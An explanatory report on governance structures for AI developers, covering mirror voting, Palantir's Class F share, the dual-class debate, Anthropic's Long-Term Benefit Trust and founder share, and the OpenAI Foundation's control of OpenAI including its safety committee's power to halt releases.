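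Under mirror voting, a shareholder uses no judgment of its own and splits its block of votes in the same proportions as the votes other shareholders cast. If they vote 60% for a proposal and 40% against, the holder casts 60% of its block for it and 40% against. This suits a charity that receives a large donation of voting shares and does not want to influence the company. It also gives a group of founders or trustees a way to vote when they cannot agree.

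Mirror voting can change the outcome when a decision needs a majority of all votes that exist, including those not cast, as most mergers of Delaware companies do. Suppose ordinary shareholders have 10 billion votes and cast 7 billion of them, 4.2 billion for a merger and 2.8 billion against. The supporters have only 42% of the ordinary votes, which would not be enough on their own. If a holder with 50.1% of all votes mirrors the result, it adds about 6.02 billion votes in favour, and the merger passes with 10.22 billion of 20.04 billion votes, or 51%. A drafter can prevent this by turning mirror voting off for mergers or by requiring a high turnout first. At Anthropic, mirror voting is the fallback when the founders cannot reach a majority, and it applies only if there is a quorum.

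### Palantir's founder share

Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments and businesses, combined several of these instruments when it listed in 2020. Its design is the main precedent for Anthropic's founder share. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* named the share after Palantir. Three Palantir founders, Alexander Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel, put 1,005,000 shares into a voting trust and exchanged them for a new class with a variable number of votes. Palantir calls it Class F, and Anthropic later used the same letter for a class with different terms.

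The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Class Action* quotes the formula from Palantir's charter. Class F generally has 49.999999% of all votes minus the votes on the founders' other shares, but never less than zero. In a hypothetical case where outside shareholders have 900 million votes and the founders' other shares have 300 million, Class F has about 600 million, so the founders have almost exactly as many votes as everyone else combined.

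Now suppose the founders sell 20 million ten-vote shares. The buyers receive one-vote shares, because Palantir's ten-vote shares normally lose the extra votes when they change hands. Outside shareholders then have 920 million votes, and the founders' other shares have 100 million. Class F rises to about 820 million votes, so the founders still hold 49.999999% of the vote. Buying shares would not change that percentage either, unless their other shares alone came to carry more than that.

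Keeping the founders just short of half the votes makes little practical difference. When a proposal needs a majority of the votes present, the founders need only one small shareholder to agree with them. In elections of directors, the formula counts all votes, including those not cast, so the founders will have a majority of the votes cast if a few other shareholders don't vote. But the charter requires 55% of all votes for transactions that would change who controls the company, so for those the founders have to persuade the holders of about a tenth of the remaining votes.

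Palantir's *Description of Capital Stock* explains how the founders use the share. Before each vote, each founder sends written instructions to the trustee, Wilmington Trust. If two founders agree, the trustee must vote the whole block their way. If no two agree, it votes the block against the proposal or, in a board election, withholds it from the nominee. The founders have also given Wilmington Trust proxies over most of their other shares, which it votes the same way as the block.

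This default favours leaving things as they are, and if only two founders remain, either can defeat most proposals alone. Anthropic's mirror voting instead leaves the decision to the public shareholders. A trust also needs a rule for when its trustees are divided. Mirror voting would let investors decide when trustees disagree about the public interest, so a vote against is probably the safer default for a merger or a charter amendment.

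Class F also works like a golden share. As long as it exists, a majority of Class F must approve any issue of preferred stock and any shareholder action taken without a meeting. A trust should want the veto over preferred stock, because otherwise a board can sometimes create stock with strong voting rights without a shareholder vote.

The founders keep their special votes only while those in the arrangement and their affiliates together own at least 100 million shares. They had about 502 million in August 2020, so they could sell four-fifths of them without losing those votes. The minimum falls when a founder leaves the arrangement. If Cohen were the last one in it, he could control almost half of the votes with about 12 million shares. A founder who resigns or loses his job at Palantir stays in the arrangement, so an executive dismissed by the board could remain the company's most powerful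 shareholder.

Outsiders may struggle to work out how many votes they have. If the other founders acknowledge it, a founder can exclude some shares from the arrangement and vote them as he likes, as Thiel has done. The Motley Fool (2020) quoted Palantir's warning that ordinary shareholders may find it "very difficult" to determine their voting power, even before a meeting. Any developer that uses a variable share could avoid this problem by publishing the exact count before every vote.

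The legality of Class F is also less settled than Palantir's years of trading might suggest. A shareholder sued in 2021, claiming that Class F broke Delaware law. In May 2022, before the court had made any findings on whether the share was valid, the parties proposed a settlement that would amend the charter and bylaws without paying shareholders anything. The Bumble ruling a year later gives drafters some support, because it upheld shares whose votes are set by a formula. But that formula multiplied the holder's economic units and did not guarantee a fixed percentage of the vote.

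### The case against unequal votes

Unequal votes used to be rare. *Initial Public Offerings* (Jay Ritter, 2026) reports that only one of the 71 companies that listed in the United States in 1980 had more than one class of shares. In 2025, 37 of 90 did (41%), including 15 of the 31 technology companies. The average for 1980 to 2025 is about 10%. The percentage can change sharply in a year, as when it fell from 33% in 2021 to 21% in 2022, so 2025 may be a peak.

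*The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) offers founders' bargaining power as an explanation for the long-term rise. When capital is plentiful, founders can choose among investors and insist on keeping control. Founder-controlled companies with unequal voting rights made up 18% of listings from 2017 to 2019. If this explanation is right, a developer should write a trust's rights into its charter while investors are competing to get in, because it may not get the same terms once it is short of money.

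Investors' main objection concerns incentives. Suppose a chief executive owns 5% of a company, has most of the votes, and spends $100 million of its money on a pet project that earns nothing. This costs the chief executive $5 million and the other shareholders $95 million, who cannot vote the chief executive's allies off the board. The less stock the controlling holder owns, the worse the problem becomes. Many investors and their advisers therefore treat "one share, one vote" as a principle.

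Defenders reply that investors know the terms when they buy and can refuse or pay less. They also argue that founders who cannot lose control can pursue projects that take years to pay off. ISS-Corporate's *Dual Class Share Structures* says the traditional reason for these structures is to protect newly listed companies from hostile takeovers. Grinapell, in a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that the structures have greater benefits and lower costs at innovative companies.

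Stock returns offer the defenders some support. Ritter compared the returns of companies that listed from 1980 to 2024 with those of established companies of similar size and valuation, starting from the first day's closing price and running for up to three years. Technology companies with several share classes beat their matches by 18.6 percentage points on average, while those with one class trailed theirs by 2.4 points. Outside technology, both groups trailed by similar amounts, 12.1 and 13.8 points.

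These figures do not show that unequal votes cause good results, because founders of the most promising companies have the most power to demand such votes, and a few enormous successes can greatly raise an average. *ISS Discusses Dual Class Shares* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) covered companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. Those with unequal votes looked more profitable than their peers, but their performance did not improve significantly more. Neither study measured harm to outsiders, and both mostly sampled companies under ordinary founders and investors, so they are weak evidence about a trust.

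The incentive objection applies differently to a public-interest owner. A trust without economic rights is meant to be willing to give up other people's profits, and its designer should tell investors so rather than promise that nothing will change. But the complaint that nobody can remove the controlling holder matters for the public too. The New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (February 2026) pressed the company about the risks that its work for federal enforcement agencies poses to civil and human rights. It noted the founders' disproportionate votes and called for stronger oversight by independent directors. Investors worried about harm to outsiders can ask Palantir for such an assessment, but they cannot outvote the founders to get one.

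The usual compromise is a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes at a set time or after a specified event. Under Bumble's charter, the extra votes end seven years after the listing or when the holders who have them own less than 7.5% of the equity. The founder also loses hers if she is no longer an employee or director. ISS-Corporate found that the number of Russell 3000 companies with sunset clauses rose between 2015 and 2022.

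These triggers make sense for founders, whose judgment may decline and whose financial interest shrinks as they sell. But a trust that is supposed to own no economic rights would fail a minimum-stake test from the start. A fixed end date is also risky, because the trust's powers might end just as the developer's models became most dangerous, and investors who disliked the trust could wait for that date.

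But a trust whose powers never expire can also decay, and a better sunset clause would take effect when that happens. The charter could suspend the trustees' votes if most of their seats stayed empty for six months, and let a court appoint replacements at the request of the trust's enforcer. The votes should not pass to management or investors in the meantime, because either group would then gain from keeping the seats empty.

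## Worked example: Anthropic's trust, founders' company and five share classes

Anthropic divides control between two bodies. A purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), chooses most of the directors. The founders' company, Founder LLC, can win most other shareholder votes on its own. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 and the founders' voting share while preparing for its stock-market listing of 19 November 2026.

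### The trust as Anthropic designed it in 2023

Anthropic first wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company had time to revise the plan and ask outside lawyers to look for weaknesses in it. Anthropic then amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds.

When Anthropic announced the trust, it argued that customers, workers and suppliers can refuse a bad deal or negotiate better terms, but members of the public whom a dangerous model might harm have no contract to negotiate. Since public benefit corporation status does not make directors answerable to those people, Anthropic wanted a shareholder that would hold the directors to account on the public's behalf. It expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary business and concentrate on rare decisions with very large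 consequences, for example by making sure that the company's leaders had a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks and not just to be first to release them.

The number of directors the trust could elect rose in stages as time passed and the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Investors in the 2023 funding round and later rounds received a board seat of their own.

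Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. None could have a financial interest in the company. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety, and Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. The other three led charities: Kanika Bahl at Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah at the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Zach Robinson at Effective Ventures US.

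Most changes to the arrangement needed the consent of the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. A supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees' consent, but the required supermajority increased as the trust gained seats.

Anthropic's announcement did not give the size of those supermajorities, and critics objected that outsiders could not tell how secure the trust was. If the threshold were two-thirds, the founders and a few large investors might assemble the votes for a change in a week, but if it were 95%, one investor with 6% could block it.

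Critics also complained that the trust was slow to fill its seats. Directors it appointed became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. That was within the four years Anthropic had allowed. But when the business ethicist Ewan Kingston reviewed the trust's influence in 2026, he answered "Kinda" to the question of whether it really elected a majority.

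Anthropic gave reasons for both features in its original announcement. It argued that a young company works best with simple governance and needs more checks as its effects on society grow, so it phased in the trust's power. It kept a way around the trustees because it regarded the trust as an experiment and was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". These are reasonable grounds for going slowly and allowing amendments, but they do not explain the secrecy, because a company can publish a voting threshold and still change it later.

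### Five classes of shares

The charter that took effect with the listing has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors, with a further approval needed for one seat; generally no other votes | None |
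| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | None on general matters, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |

The general vote fills the three board seats that the trust does not. Founder LLC's share has a majority of that vote, so the founders can choose all three directors if they agree. They cannot use the share to elect or remove the trust's four directors.

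*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. Without that seat, the trust and the founders can each fill three, so neither side has a majority. Approval by someone independent of management is a modest protection against an eccentric choice. But if the founders or management can withhold approval, they can prevent the trust from choosing a majority of the board. The effect also depends on what happens to the seat during a disagreement. Keeping the previous director favours whichever side likes that director, while leaving the seat empty could split the board three to three.

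The rule that trustees must have no financial interest does not apply to directors. Financial Express reports from the prospectus that Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, has 9,410 shares as restricted stock units. They were worth about $840,000 at the 20 November closing price of $88.91. That is probably a small sum to Hastings, a billionaire co-founder of Netflix, but stock pay on this scale could influence a director with less money. A trust that wants its directors as well as its trustees to be disinterested could ask the company to pay directors in cash.

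The trust was meant to make Anthropic's board more independent of commercial interests, but it has also made it easier for a senior manager to take part in governance decisions. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, treats the company as "controlled" because the trust elects a majority of its board. Controlled companies do not need an independent nominating and corporate governance committee. According to KSL, Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, on that committee.

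### How the founders use their share

Founder LLC's seven members are chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann is not a member, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and the prospectus describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder". The company's documents therefore determine membership, regardless of who helped start it.

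Each member has one vote on how to use the Class F share. A majority decides most matters, though some need a higher threshold. Any four members can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, and the Amodeis need two of the other five to agree with them. This gives the chief executive less power than he would have if he held the share himself. But all seven founders have senior jobs at Anthropic, so the people who could outvote him also work for him. Brown is the chief compute officer, Kaplan the chief science officer and McCandlish the chief architect, while Clark leads the Anthropic Institute and Olah leads interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models.

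The founders can vote their personal Class A shares however they like. Each founder's holdings came to about 1.6% of the general vote after the listing, so together they add about 11 percentage points. When the founders agree, they have about 61% of the vote.

Seven members voting yes or no will always produce a majority, but the vote can still fall short of the required majority if someone abstains, a founder leaves, or a decision needs more than four votes. The fallback is then mirror voting, based on the Class A votes. The founders still have some influence in that case, because they own about 22% of Class A. If holders of 70% of Class A vote, including all the founders, the founders cast about 32% of the votes, though founders who disagree would presumably cast some of those against one another.

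If Founder LLC has fewer than three qualifying founders for 90 days in a row, a further period of 450 days begins, after which Anthropic buys back its share for nothing. The whole process takes about a year and a half. Libnanews explains that other events, including the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement. Otherwise, it lasts as long as three qualifying founders remain, and if only three remain, any two of them could direct a majority of the general vote.

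The criteria for a founder to "qualify" matter because the founders plan to give away their wealth. When Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the structure in September 2026, The Information reported that three of the seven would have to keep a minimum number of shares. A founder who gives away 80% of a holding has to meet that minimum with the remaining 20%. If the minimum were too high, the most generous founders would be the first to lose their votes, so a drafter should set it low or count donated shares towards it.

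After the founders' share ends, Class A holders will choose the three directors outside the trust's control. The trust will keep its appointment rights if Class T still exists. The board will also split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. This could make the trust's directors harder to remove, because Delaware law lets shareholders remove members of such a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. If a trust is meant to have the power to replace its directors for poor judgment, the charter should preserve that power after the board is staggered.

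### Who can overrule or replace the trustees

The conditions for amending the Class T share are separate from the events that end Class F. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees. Employees take part through their Class E votes, which depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

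In 2023, the danger for the trustees was that investors would gather a supermajority against them. Now the company's insiders are a danger too. Employees may be a better check than investors, since many presumably joined Anthropic because of its mission. But they also work for the founders and own stock whose price could fall if the trust delays a product. The founders need employees' votes most during a dispute with the trust, when management can speak to the staff every day and the trustees may hardly know the staff at all.

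The charter also provides that if Class T disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors must still follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. This is much weaker protection than a trust that picks the directors, because the law gives a board wide discretion over how to balance that purpose against profit.

The trustees choose their successors by majority vote, after giving advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Since Daniela Amodei is to sit on that committee, a leading member of management will know about a new trustee before the appointment is final. The notice gives the company time to lobby against a candidate it dislikes, but not the power to veto one.

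Trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit. One of the five seats was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. The vacancy makes it easier for cautious or absent trustees to stop the trust from acting, because two of the remaining four can prevent a majority. Shah, the chair, works in global health. If AI safety is the trust's main concern, the vacant seat would suit someone who can judge a technical safety report without relying on management's summary.

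### Partners, pledges and the Public Benefit Fund

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google owned 13.4%. These figures exclude extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Both companies hold Class N shares, so neither takes part in general votes. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, also bought Class N shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing.

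These companies have other ways to influence Anthropic. Many supply it with chips or computing capacity, and their contracts determine when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. Google had conditionally agreed to provide up to $20 billion. It then provided half of that by buying $10 billion of stock, and the other half remained conditional. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, removing a partner's votes does little to limit its influence if the company depends on it for computers.

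Class N shares generally gain votes when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so large sales by Amazon or Google would dilute the public's votes and the founders' personal votes. Such sales would not affect the 50.1% share or the trust's seats.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the closing price on 20 November, a typical founder's holding was worth about $21 billion, counting stock options at the full share price. A founder who kept the pledge would give away about $17 billion and retain about $4 billion. Together, the seven founders would donate almost $120 billion.

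The pledge reduces the founders' personal interest in the share price, but it may not make them much more willing to delay a profitable model. If a delay lowered the share price by 10%, each founder would lose about $400 million personally, and the causes that founder supports would lose about $1.7 billion. A founder who wants to fight disease with that money may find the charitable loss harder to accept than the personal one.

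The donations need not reduce the founders' votes by much either. If each founder gave away 80% of their shares and the votes attached to them, the group would still have about 52% of the general vote because of Founder LLC. The founders may also keep the votes on some shares they donate. Dario Amodei has irrevocable proxies over 4.6 million shares belonging to donor-advised funds, though these are only about 2% of the shares he can vote. If the founders used the same method for all of their gifts, they could give away most of their wealth and keep nearly all of their personal votes.

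Anthropic has also contributed 5% of its stock to a Public Benefit Fund. That stake would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic expected before the listing. The fund holds Class N shares, which don't count in general votes, so whoever controls it will have a great deal of money to give away but no direct say over Anthropic.

Control of the fund could still affect how well outsiders supervise the company. Researchers who test AI models and organisations that campaign for regulation often depend on grants. If Anthropic's managers could choose the fund's board or approve its grants, these groups might hesitate to criticise the company. An independent board would reduce that problem, although its directors would still know that the fund grows with Anthropic's share price. The fund could deal with this by selling its shares steadily, regardless of how the company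 is doing.

### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic's management plans to release a new model in four weeks. The trustees hear about it early, read the test results and conclude that the model could help criminals attack hospitals. They want a three-month delay so that engineers can improve the safeguards. The chief executive thinks the existing safeguards are good enough.

The trustees first look for evidence from outside the company. An obvious source is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models. In September 2026, newsletter writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR has a conflict of interest because some of its funding can be traced to an Anthropic shareholder. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it, and METR says it refuses money from AI developers. An unverified allegation is a weak reason to distrust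 METR's results, but management could raise it in an argument, so the trustees would be wise to pay for a second opinion.

They then take their concerns to the board. The members of its safety and risk committee at the time of the listing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A delay needs the support of four of the seven directors, so the trust's four directors can order one together even if the other three object. The founders cannot overturn the decision with their 50.1%, because shareholders do not vote on releases and the general vote cannot remove the trust's directors.

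Anthropic could afford the delay, so cost would be a weak argument against it. About $70.7 billion of the company's contractual commitments fall due in the year from 30 September 2026, an average of roughly $18 billion every three months. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and estimates that it netted another $117 billion from the listing and the private sale. Management would have a better chance of persuading the board by arguing that a competitor will release a similar model anyway and take Anthropic's customers. On thezvi's reading, the prospectus tells investors that the business will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI.

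Now suppose one of the trust's four directors accepts management's argument. The board votes four to three against the delay, and the trustees have to decide whether to replace that director. If the director holds one of the three ordinary trust seats, the trustees can remove the director and appoint someone who shares their concerns. If they have a candidate ready and the removal procedure is quick, they might make the change before the release.

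If the director holds the seat that needs further approval, the trustees could remove the director but fail to get a replacement approved. The board would then split three to three. A tie would not be enough to order a delay, so management would release the model on schedule.

The founders can respond by asking the employees to join them in overruling the trust. Organising that vote would probably take longer than four weeks, so it may come too late to affect this release. But the trustees know that the founders could still hold the vote afterwards, and might accept a one-month delay rather than risk their powers by insisting on three months.

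A determined board could also dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, for resisting its decision. He would still own about 3.2% of Class A, and he would keep his vote in Founder LLC if he still qualified as a member. The new chief executive would have to work with senior colleagues who control the general vote and might want Amodei back.

### The case for the design

Anthropic argues that under ordinary corporate governance, if shareholders choose all the directors and pay them in stock, the directors have a strong incentive to put profits ahead of the safety of people outside the company. With the trust in place, most of the board answers to the trust instead of the shareholders.

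The founders' share is meant to guard against a different danger, which Anthropic has long warned about, that powerful AI could fall into authoritarian or criminal hands. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the company says in its prospectus that its structure will make it harder to push through an unwanted merger, mount a hostile bid or remove directors. It also describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

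The case for the combination is strongest when someone wants to buy the company. In Delaware, a merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders. Suppose a government's investment fund offers twice the market price for Anthropic because it wants the models for surveillance. The trust's directors can vote the bid down even if the founders are tempted by the money, and the founders can defeat it in the shareholder vote even if the trust's directors like it. The buyer has to persuade both groups, which is harder than persuading one chief executive with a majority of the votes.

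Sharing the founders' power among seven people is also better than giving it to one. The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic's plan with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. The Anthropic founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. A group with that history may be able to tell its chief executive that he is wrong, though long friendships can also make people reluctant to disagree.

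### The case against it

The main objection is that the same people run Anthropic and control most of its shareholder votes. Investors who think management has become reckless cannot replace the three directors chosen by the general vote unless the founders agree or cannot reach a majority among themselves. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A stock that they cannot change the outcome "regardless of how they vote". It also says that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

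thezvi expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely and the trust to take over only after enough of them leave. By then, Anthropic may already have built the systems it worries about most. The blogger also describes the trust as a good-governance body and not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds give this some support. Experience of running a large health charity is useful for spotting a weak budget or a badly run board, but it does not prepare someone to judge whether a safety test missed a dangerous capability. Trustees without that knowledge could hire people who have it, but they would need to know when to ask.

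Critics also doubt that the company's leaders will accept large losses for the sake of safety. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin questioned what kind of company Anthropic had become. Calvin pointed to its enormous computing deals and to the 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including delaying a model called Mythos, strictly filtering biological information, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5% of the stock to the Public Benefit Fund.

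The blogger agrees that Anthropic lost a great deal through these decisions, but thinks it had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons. Either way, the decisions are evidence about the founders' values, not about the trust. A company whose founders care about safety may behave well for years without the trustees having to do anything difficult. The trust matters most if the founders change their minds, or if competition persuades them that caution is no longer viable, and appointing directors in quiet years does little to test how the trustees would act then.

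Anthropic could make the trust more useful in such a crisis without taking away the founders' share. For instance, the charter could let the trustees delay a release by 30 days on their own authority, once per model, while the full board considers the evidence. The trustees would no longer have to replace a director before they could delay a release, but the founders would still control the general vote and the board would still make the final decision.

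## Worked example: the OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI

OpenAI has a committee that can stop a model's release on its own authority, a safeguard that Anthropic lacks. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. But in September 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors made up the company's entire board.

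### How investors pressed for change

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Its founding document ruled out advancing "the private gain of any person", according to *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's later restructuring.

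A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Investors' returns were capped, and any profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary's management, and the mission came before profit in all of its decisions. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned.

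As OpenAI needed more money, its investors gained more influence. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion from 2019 onwards and reportedly had a claim on about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. In late 2024, other investors supplied $6.6 billion. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that this money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company, with ordinary shares and no caps on profit.

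Those investors could put pressure on the nonprofit without any votes. If its board refused to restructure, OpenAI would owe them $6.6 billion at a time when it was spending more than it earned. The board could still refuse, but it would have to find the money elsewhere, probably from investors who also wanted a restructuring.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan under which a public benefit corporation would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder. Press reports put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, which was 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

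Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had started a review two months earlier. Her office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out. She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all.

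In a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain objected that control was not enough, because directors of the new company would no longer have to put the mission first unless its charter said so. The final agreement, in October 2025, gave critics part of what they wanted.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Controls management | Votes of a minority shareholder | Appoints all directors and can halt releases |
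| Mission ahead of profit | In all decisions | In none | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion | 26% at closing, plus a warrant |
| Nonprofit's say over AGI | Reserved for it to govern | None | No special right |

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the source for most of this comparison, calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan but still contrary to the mission. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on returns, but no right to choose directors. The attorneys general could win concessions because OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not object. After giving it, they could still enforce the agreed terms but had much less leverage to obtain new ones.

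### Class N and the removal of directors

The Foundation holds all of OpenAI's Class N common stock. The two attorneys general recorded the rights that go with it in the restructuring agreements, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the more detailed public text. As long as the Foundation holds Class N, it alone can appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

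- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the part of its charter that states the mission
- sell itself or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other stock that votes on the election of directors
- change the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N.

The item on stock with voting rights over directors exempts Class B common stock, which the company can issue in acquisitions without the Foundation's approval. This suggests that Class B carries some vote over directors, presumably on removing them.

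The California agreement gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but omits that word for removing them. Not For Private Gain explains that this is because the company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. However, the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

OpenAI's *Our structure* mentions the Foundation's power to replace directors but not the shareholders' power to remove them. It does give the shareholdings needed to judge how serious the shareholders' power is. When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation had 26% of the equity, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes against removing a director, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support the removal. Microsoft could therefore block it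 by abstaining.

When OpenAI issues new shares, the Foundation keeps its right to appoint directors, but other shareholders can remove them more easily. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3%, and holders of 86% of the other shares could now remove a director. If the stake fell further, to 10%, holders of 74% of the other shares could.

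On a nine-member board, shareholders could remove three directors in a year. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so shareholders could not install their own candidates. They could still punish a director who had voted to delay a profitable model, which might deter other directors from voting the same way. A drafter could prevent this by giving the holder of Class N the sole power to remove directors without cause, and leaving shareholders a remedy only for serious misconduct.

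The approval list may also have a gap, because it does not name the rule that directors must put the mission first in safety decisions. If that rule is outside the part of the charter that states the mission, the company's lawyers might argue that the company can change it without the Foundation's approval. Any change would still need support from directors the Foundation appointed, and would break OpenAI's promises to both states. Even so, a drafter should name the most important clause in the list.

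### The stake and the warrant

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at closing. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares in future. If OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation receives extra equity, and the amount grows with the price. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would take OpenAI's valuation from $500 billion at closing to $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant could yield.

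Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that, before the deal closed, Zvi Mowshowitz argued a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. He reasoned that the nonprofit had a claim on everything above the profit caps, which would be worth trillions if AGI went well. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the price properly, because the details of the caps and the warrant are secret.

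Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed, which could bias decisions about releasing models. According to OpenAI, the number of extra shares depends on the share price when the 15 years end, so a three-month delay in 2026 would have little effect on the warrant unless it permanently weakened the company. The Foundation's ordinary stake is the bigger problem. At a value of $190 billion, it would lose $19 billion if the share price fell 10%.

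Taylor, who chairs both boards, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the Foundation can spend, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society against the risks of AI. He presents this link as an advantage, but it also makes the Foundation a biased judge of OpenAI's releases unless something keeps its financial interest out of those decisions.

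### The mission-only rule and the power to halt a release

The restructuring agreements are meant to do that through a rule in the company's charter. On safety and security issues, directors must consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders or any other interest. The same rule covers members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board. Since the Foundation is a stockholder, the rule should stop directors and SSC members from considering its $19 billion loss.

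Directors of an ordinary PBC may release a risky model partly because it benefits investors, but an OpenAI director could not lawfully give that reason. The director could still argue for release on the basis of the mission, for example by saying that the model will help doctors and teachers, or that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals if AGI is to benefit humanity. The rule therefore excludes openly commercial reasons but leaves a good deal of room for arguments that people sincerely believe and that also serve commercial interests.

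Its reach is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". A decision to release a model that can write computer viruses is clearly covered, but lobbying against a safety law may not be. In a September review of how OpenAI had kept its promises, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked whether the SSC had any input into the company's contract with the Pentagon.

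The SSC's powers have grown since OpenAI (2024) announced its creation in May of that year. At the time, the committee made recommendations to the full board, and its members included Altman. Under the restructuring agreements, it can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings as an observer.

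Unlike a trust that has to replace directors first, the SSC could stop a dangerous release within days. The California agreement goes further and promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. With an approval right, the company would have to wait for a slow committee to decide before releasing a model, whereas a veto alone would let it release the model in the meantime.

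The public cannot tell which of these applies, because the right is in an unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company. The September 2024 board resolution that defines the SSC's authority is also unpublished. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract and to notice of material changes in the committee's authority, so at least one outsider can check. If management ignored the SSC, the Foundation could presumably sue for breach of contract, but that decision might fall to the Foundation's board, most of whose members are also directors of the company.

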